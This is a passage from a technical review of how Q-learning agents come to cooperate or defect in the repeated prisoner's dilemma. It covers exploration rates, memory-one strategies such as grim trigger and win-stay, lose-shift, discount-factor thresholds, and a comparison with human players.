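One learner averaged about 2.75 per round and the other about 2.45, compared with 1 for mutual defection and 3 for constant mutual cooperation. So the cycle can favour one learner over the other, an effect that cannot appear in a model with identical learners. Wunder and colleagues also ran a policy-gradient method on the same game, and it ended in mutual defection.

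Sometimes the fourth phase leads to permanent defection instead. If both learners defect while their estimates are below a threshold, the estimate for cooperating falls faster than the estimate for defecting and never becomes the higher of the two again. For these payoffs and settings, Wunder and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 1.2, only slightly above 1.15, the average reward for defecting against a partner that defects 95% of the time. Defection therefore becomes permanent only after the estimates have lost nearly all the value they gained from earlier cooperation.

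Memoryless learners find it difficult to recover cooperation once they have lost it. Compte (2023) calls this a Q-trap in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, since retitled *Learned Collusion*. The learners' estimates favour the action that keeps rewards low, and occasional exploration doesn't get them out. In Compte's account, memoryless learners alternate between high-value and low-value phases. Within a high-value phase, periods of cooperation give way to disorganised periods of one-sided and mutual defection. A disorganised period can bring the two learners' estimates back into line, so that they resume cooperating at the same time. If it lasts too long, the pair falls into the trap.

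To escape mutual defection, both learners must try cooperating in the same round. At the defection equilibrium described earlier, with estimates of 1.5 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, random exploration produces mutual cooperation in only one round out of 400. With α = 0.05, one such round raises the estimate for cooperating from 0.5 to about 0.64, still far below 1.5. Between these rounds, the learner usually cooperates alone several times, and each time the estimate falls again.

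Compte also finds that random variation in payoffs makes cooperation harder to maintain. The effect is strongest when each learner's payoff varies independently, because the learners are then less likely to change their behavior together. Published simulations mostly use fixed payoffs, so they may overstate how well this kind of cooperation would last when payoffs vary.

The effect of low exploration may depend on whether the exploration rate ε is fixed or shrinks towards zero during training. Wunder and colleagues found that, with a fixed ε, a non-converging pair stays in mutual cooperation for a time proportional to 1/ε, so less exploration means more cooperation. But Compte reports that memoryless estimates fail to support collusion when ε shrinks towards zero.

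### Two million steps of cooperation

Boltzmann learners can also cooperate because they almost stop testing defection. Goll and colleagues ran pairs of memoryless learners with the standard payoffs, a learning rate of 0.01, a temperature of 1 and γ = 0.8. One pair, which started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, cooperated almost constantly for about two million steps. It then entered a lopsided phase in which one learner almost always defected and the other cooperated about a quarter of the time. After that, the two learners' cooperation rates settled into a lasting oscillation. Another pair, which started at 0.5 and 0.48, quickly entered the lopsided phase and began to oscillate after about 70,000 steps.

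The first phase can last so long because of the exploration rule. Permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Suppose a learner's estimate for cooperating has reached 15 while its estimate for defecting is still 1. At a temperature of 1, the learner then defects about once in 1.2 million rounds. When it does, the target is 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, which is higher than the value of cooperating. But with a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate for defecting only rises from 1 to 1.16, which makes the next defection about 17% more likely. Behaviour looks constant while this estimate slowly rises. Goll and colleagues call this a metastable phase, one that lasts a long time without being an equilibrium.

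The lopsided phase has a similar cause. If learner B almost never cooperates, learner A's accurate estimates are 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, which makes A cooperate about 27% of the time. Against that behaviour, B's accurate estimates would be about 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting, and B would cooperate in roughly a fifth of rounds. But B rarely cooperates, so its estimate for cooperating takes a long time to reach 9.1.

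When that estimate catches up, B cooperates more often and A's rewards rise. A defects more than it cooperates, so its estimate for defecting rises first and its cooperation drops almost to zero. This reduces B's rewards and lowers B's estimate for defecting, so B's cooperation rises sharply. The learners have now swapped roles, and the sequence repeats with a shorter period, with each learner still adjusting to behaviour the other has already abandoned.

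The game does have an equilibrium for these learners. If both cooperate with probability q, accurate estimates differ by 1 + q, so q has to satisfy

q = 1 / (1 + exp(1 + q))

The solution is about 0.23. The discount factor γ doesn't appear in the equation, but it determines whether learners stay near the solution. Goll and colleagues find that, at a temperature of 1, the equilibrium is stable when γ is below about 0.75. Above that, pairs whose starting probabilities differ even slightly end up oscillating. The effect of γ is different at other temperatures.

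A higher discount factor makes the errors from outdated estimates larger. If a learner's average reward permanently changes by 1, the correct value of both estimates changes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0 and 5 at γ = 0.8. The correct gap between the two estimates is only about 1.2 at equilibrium, so at γ = 0.8 an estimate that lags behind such a change can be wrong by several times the gap that is supposed to guide the learner's choice.

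The metastable cooperation did not appear at γ = 0.8 when Goll and colleagues started the estimates around 25, the largest long-run value the game allows. High starting estimates favoured cooperation in the ε-greedy experiments, but metastable cooperation under Boltzmann exploration needs a large gap between the estimates, and high starting values leave less room for that gap to develop.

### What the replicator models left out

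Earlier mathematical models predicted none of this behaviour. In 2003 Karl Tuyls and colleagues connected Boltzmann Q-learning with the replicator equations of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads according to how much better it does than the average. For the standard prisoner's dilemma, their model reduces to

dp/dt = α p (1 − p) [ −(1 + q)/τ − ln(p/(1 − p)) ]

where p is one learner's probability of cooperating, q is its partner's and τ is the temperature. The first term in the brackets pushes towards defection. The second comes from exploration and pushes p back towards one half. At a temperature of 1, two learners that follow this equation approach a cooperation probability of 0.23 within a few hundred steps and stay there, whatever the discount factor.

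The derivation implicitly assumes that each learner corrects both of its estimates at every step, an assumption Goll and colleagues trace through the later literature. The discounted future value then enters both estimates equally and cancels out of their difference, so the two learners' cooperation probabilities are enough to describe the pair. An actual Q-learner corrects only the estimate for the action it takes, so one with a 1% chance of cooperating corrects its estimate for cooperating once in 100 rounds on average. Predicting what it does next requires both of its estimates and both of its partner's. Goll and colleagues' model multiplies each update by the probability of taking that action, and it reproduces the metastable phases and the oscillation.

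Michael Kaisers and Tuyls identified the discrepancy between Q-learning and the equations in 2010, but they changed the algorithm to fit the equations by giving rarely chosen actions larger updates. A 2019 model by Wolfram Barfuss and colleagues describes learners that collect a large batch of rounds before each update. Some later papers applied the original equations to ordinary Q-learning without mentioning the problem. Gomes and Kowalczyk had already pointed out in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning* (2009) that ε-greedy exploration produces different dynamics.

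When a replicator model predicts rapid convergence to defection, the prediction applies to learners that correct all their estimates at similar speeds. It agrees with Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem about such learners but is weak evidence about ordinary Q-learning.

### Exploitation and short training runs

Goll and colleagues describe metastable cooperation as exploitable, and the extent can be calculated from the update rule. If a program that always defects replaces the partner of the Boltzmann learner with estimates of 15 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, the learner receives 0 each time it cooperates, but its estimate for cooperating falls by only 0.2%. After 550 rounds the estimate is about 5, and the learner still cooperates about 98% of the time. During those rounds the defector earns close to 5 per round instead of 3.

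An ε-greedy learner in Banchio and Mantegazza's cycle is much less vulnerable, because its two estimates are almost equal. Suppose both are 35 when its partner begins to defect permanently. Ignoring exploration, each round of cooperating lowers one estimate by 0.085, and each round of defecting lowers the other by 0.075. The learner therefore keeps switching between the two actions and cooperates about 47% of the time at first. The defector earns about 2.8 per round, more than the 2 it would get from mutual defection but less than the 3.6 it gave up. Constant defection leaves the defector worse off in this case, even though the learner has no memory and no strategy for punishing defection.

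A program that always cooperated would have no such protection. Compte notes that an ordinary Q-learner paired with one would eventually discover, by occasionally experimenting, that defecting yields a higher payoff. Two memoryless learners can therefore cooperate for a long time even though either would learn to exploit a partner that always cooperated.

A training run that ends in cooperation shows what those learners did from those starting values over that number of rounds. It doesn't establish that they have reached an equilibrium or that defecting would be unprofitable. But if a system will operate for only 100,000 rounds, it may not matter that its cooperation would break down after two million.

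Running the simulation for longer does not reliably solve this problem. At γ = 0.97, Goll and colleagues' model contains a path that starts with both learners cooperating 90% of the time and stays near full cooperation for longer than any feasible simulation, although the equations show that it is not an equilibrium. They recommend examining all the estimates as well as the behaviour, since a slow drift in one estimate may be the only visible sign that a phase will end. A researcher can also make a trained learner defect repeatedly while its partner continues to learn. In the two-million-step run, that would have raised the outdated estimate for defecting within a few hundred trials instead of leaving that update to chance.

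## Memory and discounting

Once both learners can see the last round, cooperating can change what the partner does next. The discount factor γ cancelled out for memoryless learners, but it matters here because cooperation can be worthwhile only if the learner gives later rewards enough weight.

### Best replies in every state

The table shows what four well-known strategies do after each possible round. The learner's own action comes first, so CD means the learner cooperated and its partner defected.

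| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |

Yuki Usui and Masahiko Ueda tested all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*. In their model, the players take turns learning the best reply to each other's current strategy. Two players with the same strategy stop changing only if it is the best reply to itself in all four states, including states the pair would reach only by mistake. A Nash equilibrium doesn't require best replies in states the pair never reaches, but a Q-learner keeps separate estimates for every state and eventually visits them all through exploration. Only always defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift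 can meet this condition over a range of discount factors.

Most learners update at the same time rather than in turns. Geng and colleagues prove that a similar test works for simultaneous ε-greedy Q-learners with a small learning rate. A strategy is stable if, in every state, the action it prescribes is strictly better than any other. The same test applies to actor-critic learners, which adjust action probabilities directly using value estimates.

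### How patient the learners must be

To find the thresholds, suppose the partner follows the strategy and nobody explores. The learner compares cooperating now with defecting now, following the same strategy from the next round on in either case.

Always defect is the best reply to itself at any discount factor, because cooperating once replaces P with S and changes nothing later.

A grim-trigger partner cooperates after CC. Continued cooperation is worth R/(1 − γ), while defecting brings T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is better if

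R/(1 − γ) > T + γP/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives R > (1 − γ)T + γP, which rearranges to

γ > (T − R)/(T − P)

In the other three states the partner will defect from now on, so the learner does better by defecting too.

A partner playing win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after CC and DD. If the learner defects, it receives T, and the mismatch makes both players defect in the next round. They have then chosen the same action, so they return to cooperation. The two options differ only in their first two rounds, and cooperating is better if

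R + γR > T + γP

which rearranges to

γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

After CD or DC, the partner defects. A learner that also defects receives P and then R, whereas one that cooperates receives S and then P, because another mismatch makes the partner defect again. Defecting is therefore better in these states at any γ.

Win-stay, lose-shift requires more patience than grim trigger because its punishment lasts one round instead of forever. The table compares the patience thresholds in several games, including the shared-pool game in which Banchio and Mantegazza studied memoryless learners.

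| Game | Payoffs T, R, P, S | Grim trigger: γ above | Win-stay, lose-shift: γ above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | 3, 2, 0, −1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Standard game | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 (never stable) |
| Usui and Ueda's simulations | 6, 4, 1, 0 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Shared pool, g = 1.8 | 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | 1/9 | 1/8 |
| Shared pool, g = 1.2 | 3.2, 2.4, 2, 1.2 | 2/3 | 2 (never stable) |

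In the donation game, the formulas simplify to c/b and c/(b − c). With the standard payoffs, a player who defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round. Any discounting makes that worthwhile, so win-stay, lose-shift is unstable whenever γ is below 1.

Bertrand and colleagues state the correct threshold for win-stay, lose-shift in their formal result, but a paragraph shortly afterward puts T − P in the numerator instead of T − R. This must be a misprint, since the fraction would then exceed 1 in every prisoner's dilemma. Their main experiments use the shared-pool game at g = 1.8 with γ = 0.6, well above the correct threshold of 1/8.

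### Why tit-for-tat fails

Against a tit-for-tat partner in the donation game, a player who cooperates loses c now and gains b one round later, in all four states. The best reply is to always cooperate if γb is greater than c, and to always defect if it is smaller. Tit-for-tat cooperates in two states and defects in the other two, so it is a best reply to itself only when γ is exactly c/b and the two actions are equally good.

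The same conclusion holds in the standard game. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the last round was CD. A tit-for-tat partner will cooperate next, because the learner has just cooperated. If the learner also follows tit-for-tat, it defects, and its rewards alternate between 5 and 0 for a total value of about 26.3. If it cooperates instead, both players return to mutual cooperation, which is worth 30.

Unconditional cooperation is a best reply to tit-for-tat only when γ is at least 2/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the best reply is to alternate between cooperating and defecting, and below 1/4 it is to always defect. A patient learner can therefore cooperate steadily with a fixed tit-for-tat opponent, but two learners can't settle on unconditional cooperation, because the best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to always defect.

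### Mistakes and recovery

The strategies also lead to different play after a mistake. In the example below, both players cooperate until player A defects by accident in round 1. Each cell lists A's action first.

| Round | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | D, D | D, D | C, D |
| 3 | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| 4 | D, D | C, C | C, D |

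If each player takes the unintended action in 5% of rounds (ε = 0.1 in Geng and colleagues' definition), a cooperating grim-trigger pair has almost a 10% chance of breaking down in any round. It recovers only when both players cooperate by mistake in the same round, which happens once in 400 rounds on average. In the long run, each player cooperates in only about 7% of rounds, compared with 50% for a tit-for-tat pair and 86% for a win-stay, lose-shift pair.

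These percentages assume that the strategies stay fixed, but exploration also changes which strategies are best replies. Geng and colleagues derive the exact conditions for the donation game. Grim trigger is stable if

2c / [b(1 − ε)(2 − ε)] < γ < 2c / [(1 − ε)(bε + 2c)]

and win-stay, lose-shift is stable if

γ > c / [(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)]

Both conditions also require ε < 1 − c/b. For b = 3 and c = 1 they give the following ranges.

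| ε | Grim trigger stable for γ between | Win-stay, lose-shift stable for γ above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.338 and 0.995 | 0.513 |
| 0.1 | 0.390 and 0.966 | 0.654 |
| 0.2 | 0.463 and 0.962 | 0.893 |
| 0.3 | 0.560 and 0.985 | never |

Grim trigger has an upper limit on γ because a very patient learner does better by trying to restart cooperation after a defection than by continuing to defect. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, for example, cooperating after mutual defection lowers the learner's immediate payoff by 1, and there is a 5% chance that the partner cooperates by mistake in the same round. If that happens, the pair returns to mutual cooperation, which is worth about 28.6 more to the learner than continued defection. The expected gain is 0.99 × 0.05 × 28.6, or about 1.4, which exceeds the immediate loss.

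Win-stay, lose-shift has no such upper limit, but it tolerates less exploration than grim trigger. At ε = 0.3, grim trigger is still stable for a range of discount factors, while win-stay, lose-shift is not stable for any. Its advantage is greatest for patient learners that rarely explore.

Geng and colleagues simulated learners of this kind with payoffs b = 5 and c = 1, γ = 0.999, and ε falling from 1 to 0.01. The learners initially rated defection higher in every state, but on average over 100 runs they moved from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift. At the final exploration rate, grim trigger is stable only up to γ ≈ 0.985, below the value used in the simulation, so its absence agrees with the formulas. But always defect was also stable, and the formulas don't explain why the learners left it.

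### When a learner can't test an action

Usui and Ueda checked their thresholds by running a Q-learner against a fixed partner, with α = 0.2, ε = 0.01 and all estimates starting at zero. When the partner played win-stay, lose-shift, the learner acquired that strategy at γ = 0.9 and always defect at γ = 0.2, as the threshold of 2/3 implies. When the partner played grim trigger, the learner acquired grim trigger at both values, even though 0.2 is below the threshold of 2/5. At γ = 0.2, accurate estimates after mutual cooperation would have been higher for defecting (6.25) than for cooperating (5.25).

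The discrepancy comes from a state that the learner can't revisit. Once the learner defects after mutual cooperation, its partner defects permanently, so its estimate for defecting there receives only one update. If the estimates for the next state are still zero, that update raises the estimate from 0 to 1.2. Two rounds of mutual cooperation are enough to raise the estimate for cooperating to about 1.5.

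When Usui and Ueda made the partner take the wrong action 1% of the time, mutual cooperation became possible again, so the learner could correct its estimate. At γ = 0.2, it then learned to always defect.

The two learned strategies led to nearly the same play. After its first defection against a grim-trigger partner that makes no errors, the learner defects under either strategy, except when it explores. A Q-table can therefore contain a conditionally cooperative strategy even while the pair defects in nearly every round.

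Two exploring learners can have a milder form of the same problem, since neither faces quite so unforgiving a partner. At ε = 0.01, a pair playing grim trigger returns to mutual cooperation only about once in 40,000 rounds, so estimates for that state can stay inaccurate for most of a typical training run.

### Longer memory

Remembering more rounds makes more strategies possible, but the number of estimates to learn also grows quickly.

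| Rounds remembered | States | Q-values per learner | Deterministic strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Ueda's *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) proves that three two-round strategies can be best replies to themselves, but does not test all 65,536. Two of the three are versions of grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift that respond to the round before last and ignore the most recent one. They require a higher discount factor than the originals because the punishment arrives a round later. Their thresholds are the square roots of the original ones, or about 0.58 and 0.71 in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

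The third, All-or-None, is more useful. It cooperates only if the players' actions matched in each of the last two rounds, so a single defection leads to two rounds of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. In both example games, the requirement is

γ + γ² > (T − R)/(R − P)

Each power of γ on the left represents one round of punishment. Win-stay, lose-shift has only the first term. The infinite sum is γ/(1 − γ), which gives the grim trigger threshold again. The next table compares the three strategies. The thresholds assume no exploration, and the cooperation rates assume that both players keep the strategy fixed and make mistakes 5% of the time.

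| Strategy | Rounds of punishment | Standard game: γ above | Donation game: γ above | Cooperation rate with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 (never stable) | 0.50 | 86% |
| All-or-None | 2 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 79% |
| Grim trigger | unlimited | 0.50 | 0.33 | 7% |

In the standard game, a strategy with two rounds of memory can both forgive mistakes and be stable for moderately patient players, which is impossible with only one round of memory.

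Longer memory doesn't eliminate mutual defection, however. Ueda proves that a learner gains nothing by remembering more rounds than its partner's strategy uses. If the partner always defects, the best reply is still to always defect, no matter how much the learner can remember. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift also remain equilibria when both learners have longer memories.

The extra states take time to learn. When a pair mostly plays win-stay, lose-shift with ε = 0.1, a memory-one learner tries its lower-rated action after CD about once in 420 rounds. A memory-two learner does so after two CD rounds in a row only about once in 8,900. Ueda ran no learning simulations, so the proofs don't show whether learners would find All-or-None in a reasonable time. However, Sandholm and Crites got better results with longer histories, so a larger table doesn't always make results worse.

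### What learners know about their partners

The theory above assumes that a learner sees both players' last actions. A learner that sees only its partner's last action can't play grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, because both also depend on its own last move. In a donation game between two such learners, always defect is the only deterministic strategy that is a strict best reply to itself. As with tit-for-tat, the later benefit of cooperating doesn't depend on the current state, so the best reply is either always to cooperate or always to defect.

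Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, studied learners with this restriction in a population rather than a fixed pair. Each of 32 agents had its own deep Q-network, with γ = 0.99 and payoffs based on b = 5 and c = 1. In the first experiment, the agents played randomly assigned neighbours on a network and saw only the current opponent's previous action.

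Denser networks produced more defection. On random graphs, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when the probability of a link between any two agents was above 0.2. Son and colleagues suggest that having many neighbours acts like a lower discount factor, because an agent is less likely to meet the same strategy repeatedly. The number of neighbours can't explain their results on small-world networks, where defection increased as the paths between agents became shorter although the average number of neighbours stayed the same. They propose that defection spreads faster along shorter paths, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

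In a second experiment, the agents could now choose their partners. Son and colleagues varied how long a history of the opponent the agents saw and whether the agents also saw a code identifying the opponent. They ran each of the six combinations 20 times for 200,000 rounds.

| Visible history | Mutual cooperation without identity | Mutual cooperation with identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 action | Spread within about 50,000 rounds | Below 30% at the end |
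| 5 or 10 actions | Similar final level, with a peak at about 100,000 rounds | Above 50% at the end |

Without identities, a longer history delayed cooperation but made no statistically significant difference to its final level. Son and colleagues attribute the delay to agents using the several past actions they see to distinguish unconditional cooperators from those that retaliate, and selecting the former to exploit.

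Showing agents their opponents' identities reduced cooperation when the history was short. Son and colleagues argue that a defector then needs to learn how to treat just one agent, the partner it has selected, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against many different agents. With longer histories, the agents could rely more on what an opponent had done and less on who it was.

The comparison isolates the effect of adding identities, but only where agents choose their partners. Both the network that selected a partner and the one that played the game received the identity code, so the experiment doesn't show which network caused the decline. In a game with one permanent partner, an identity code would add no information. Partner selection was also added to support cooperation, so the final cooperation rates aren't evidence about default outcomes.

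### Stable outcomes and learned outcomes

In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always defect, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift are all stable. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.9 makes cooperation sustainable, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. A higher discount factor can also make cooperation less likely, as it did in DeepMind's gridworld games.

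The thresholds also apply only when both players use the same deterministic strategy. Usui and Ueda leave open whether there are other equilibria in which the players use different strategies or randomized ones.

Kimbrough and Lu's experiments show that the thresholds are a poor guide to what agents learn. All four of their games had R = 3 and T + P = 6, so the threshold was always 1/2 for grim trigger and 1 for win-stay, lose-shift. At their γ of 0.95, the same strategies were therefore stable in all four games without exploration, yet mutual cooperation under ε-greedy exploration ranged from 1% to 35%. Learners can remain at an equilibrium once they reach it, but whether they reach it depends on factors such as how they explore, how fast they update and what estimates they start with.

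## Exploration, learning rate and starting values

Memory-one learners that give enough weight to the future can settle into always defect, grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift. Which strategy they reach depends on their starting estimates, the learning rate α, the exploration rate ε and a good deal of chance.

### From defection to cooperation in three phases

Bertrand and colleagues prove that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can leave the always-defect strategy if its starting estimates are high enough. In the simplest version of the proof, the learner never explores.

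Their experiments use the shared-pool game with g = 1.8 (T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8), where the temptation to defect is weak. Defecting against a cooperator earns T − R = 0.2 more than cooperating, an increase of about 6%, compared with 67% in the standard game.

With their discount factor of γ = 0.6, permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 9. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 6.5. The learner starts out rating defection higher in every state, and the theorem sets three main conditions on its other starting values:

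- The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection lies between 5 and 6.5.
- The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation lies between 6.5 and 9.
- The estimate for defecting after mutual defection is lower than the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation.

For example, suppose the learner's table holds 6 for cooperating and 7 for defecting after mutual defection, and 8 and 8.5 after mutual cooperation. With α = 0.1, the update rule produces the following sequence.

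| Policy | Rounds | What both players do | Estimate that causes the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1–17 | Defect every time | Defecting after mutual defection falls from 7 to just below 6 |
| Lose-shift | 18–21 | Alternate between cooperating and defecting | Defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8.5 to just below 8 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 22 onwards | Cooperate every time | None: cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 8 towards 9 |

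In the first phase both players keep receiving 2, so the estimate for defecting drifts down towards 5. The learner switches to cooperating when this estimate drops below 6, its still untested estimate for cooperating.

Both players now cooperate after mutual defection and receive 3.6, but they still defect after mutual cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues call this policy lose-shift. As the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation moves towards 6.5, the value of alternating, it drops below the estimate for cooperating. From then on the players cooperate every round, and the estimate for cooperating only rises.

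Low starting values stop this process. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection starts below 5, defecting never looks worse than cooperating, and the pair defects forever. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation starts below 6.5, the pair can keep alternating. In Bertrand and colleagues' test runs, breaking any one of their conditions kept the learner from reaching win-stay, lose-shift.

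Without exploration, two players that share a table always choose the same action, so neither ever defects alone. The learner's rule of defecting after a mismatch therefore comes from its starting table. The learner has never tested this punishment, which is supposed to protect cooperation.

Bertrand and colleagues suggest getting suitable starting values by first training the learner with purely random choices. In this game, defecting against a random partner earns 2.9 on average and cooperating earns 2.7, so the estimates settle at 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state. Although 7.05 is above the theorem's limit of 6.5, the theorem's conditions are sufficient rather than necessary. With α = 0.1 and no further exploration, the update rule still produces win-stay, lose-shift after nine rounds. A learner that explores heavily at first, as many do, can therefore acquire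 optimistic estimates without anyone intending it.

### Exploration and the shared table

Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to learners that explore. If α and ε are small enough, the learner reaches a cooperative policy with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. They count lose-shift as cooperative, although a lose-shift pair cooperates in only half of all rounds.

The test of the theorem used 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of α and ε, all with optimistic starting values. Cooperation was more likely when α and ε were both small, and it disappeared at ε = 0.2, where each player deviates in a fifth of all rounds.

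They say the loss occurs because win-stay, lose-shift is no longer stable at ε = 0.2. Under Geng and colleagues' stability condition, the limit for this game is slightly higher, about 0.26 by Bertrand and colleagues' definition of ε. But at 0.2 the correct values of cooperating and defecting after mutual cooperation differ by only about 0.12. With α = 0.1, one accidental defection by the partner lowers the estimate for cooperating by about 0.19, enough to rank defecting above cooperating. Learning noise could therefore destroy cooperation while win-stay, lose-shift is still stable.

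The result also holds for a small deep Q-network with 32 hidden units. The network first played a random opponent for about 500 iterations and then played itself while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01. Over five runs, it moved from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift at around iteration 6,000. Unlike the table-based learner, it first began to cooperate after being exploited and only later returned to defecting in that state. The settings listed for this experiment give γ = 0.8, so the network was more patient than the table-based learner.

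The main limitation of all these results is that one learner controls both players, so neither risks switching to cooperation alone.

### Two separate learners

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn gave each learner its own table. They used expected SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but values the next state by averaging over the learner's likely actions instead of taking the best one. Both games had R = 1 and P = 0. One had T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, and the other had T = 1.25 and S = −0.25.

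Barfuss and Meylahn ran an experiment in which 1,000 pairs of learners started from random estimates in the first game, with learning rate α = 0.1, exploration rate ε = 0.01 and discount factor γ = 0.98. The pairs ended up cooperating almost all the time, but took about a million rounds to do so. To find out why, Barfuss and Meylahn removed the randomness from learning and then put it back.

| How the learners update | Share reaching win-stay, lose-shift |
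|---|---|
| Exact information, switching straight to the best reply | At most 1.6% |
| Exact information, small steps | Up to 40–50% |
| Estimates from a limited sample of rounds | Over 80% |

In the first row, each player knows the other's current strategy and immediately adopts the best reply to it. At most 4 of the 256 possible strategy pairs then lead to win-stay, lose-shift, whatever the payoffs and settings. The second row still assumes exact information, but each update moves the estimates only part of the way. With γ = 0.99 and both α and ε below about 0.1, up to half of 250 random starting points led to cooperation. With a higher α or ε, most led to always defect.

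The learners in the third row kept their strategies fixed while collecting a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, then updated from the averages. Learners with exact information mostly end up defecting at the learning rate used here, α = 0.3, but the share of these batch learners playing win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80%.

Barfuss and Meylahn repeated this experiment with batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds and found that nearly all pairs cooperated under many of the settings. Higher learning rates usually produced cooperation sooner but sometimes produced less of it. Too little exploration slowed learning, and ε = 0.3 led to little cooperation. By their stability formula, win-stay, lose-shift needs a γ of at least about 0.93 to be an equilibrium in the first game when ε is 0.3. They used a γ of 0.99, so it was still an equilibrium, but the learners rarely reached it.

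All of these cooperation rates come from very patient learners. The experiments don't measure how often learners with a γ of 0.7 or 0.8 would find win-stay, lose-shift.

Training time also matters. The batch learners needed about 100,000 rounds, a tenth as many as the learners that updated after every round. Batching may not be the only reason, since the batch learners also had higher learning and exploration rates. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites saw little cooperation between learners in 1996 because they ran too few rounds with too little exploration.

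### How noise gets learners out of defection

Always defecting is stable on average, but a learner sees only a limited number of rounds, so its experience can differ a lot from the average.

Suppose two learners play a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and each defects except in the 5% of rounds in which it cooperates by exploration. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the average reward from each batch replaces the old estimate. After mutual defection, cooperating earns −0.75 on average and defecting earns 0.25. Cooperating looks better to a learner only if its partner happens to cooperate in more than a quarter of the rounds in which the learner itself cooperates.

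A batch of 60 rounds contains about three such trials. The chance that the partner cooperates in at least one of three is 14%, and one is enough to make cooperation look better. A batch of 2,000 rounds contains about 100 trials, and the chance that the partner cooperates in more than 25 of them is less than one in a billion.

When both learners happen to explore in the same round, each records that cooperating brought a reward of 4, so they are more likely to switch to cooperation together, much as two players with a shared table do. If they then learn to keep cooperating, a high γ makes the advantage of win-stay, lose-shift large enough to survive most unlucky batches.

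Geng and colleagues show that the size of the noise is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the number of rounds in a batch, so a batch four times as large has half the noise. This gives a reason why their memory-one learners, which updated from batches of only 64 rounds, left always defect even though it was stable.

They tested the effect of batch size directly in a stag hunt, with payoffs of R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. A single learner played both sides and started out preferring defection. It switched to cooperation sooner with smaller batches, while large batches kept it defecting. When exploration is rare, the rates of leaving each outcome are roughly proportional to

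exp(−B/(16α)) for leaving defection

exp(−4B/α) for leaving cooperation

The second exponent is 64 times as large as the first, so the learner escapes from defection far more often than it falls back. A higher learning rate increases the noise and makes both transitions easier.

These formulas don't carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even when the game is played once, so noise only has to move the learner from one equilibrium to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, noise can move the learner to cooperation in this way only if memory and patience have already made cooperation stable. The evidence that noise does this comes from simulations. Barfuss and Meylahn found no consistent effect across their settings when they varied the batch size in the prisoner's dilemma.

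### Q-learners and human players

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people playing the same repeated games. The games had payoffs of T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and combined three values of R (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors. For the human players, the discount factor was the probability that the game would continue after each round. The human results for four of the twelve combinations came from new laboratory experiments with 240 participants, and the rest came from earlier studies.

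The main simulations used 1,000 pairs of memory-one learners per combination, with separate tables and α = 0.15. Exploration faded out during training, and the amount was set so that random choices alone would test each table entry about 20 times, or 1,000 times in other simulations. After training, each pair played 1,000 rounds without learning or exploring.

| γ | R | Learners, 20 random tests | Learners, 1,000 random tests | Humans |
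|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 48 | 3% | 0% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 31% | 27% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 32 | 9% | 0% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 39% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 48 | 66% | 81% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 38% | 8% | 52% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 55% | 85% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 60% | 91% | 88% |

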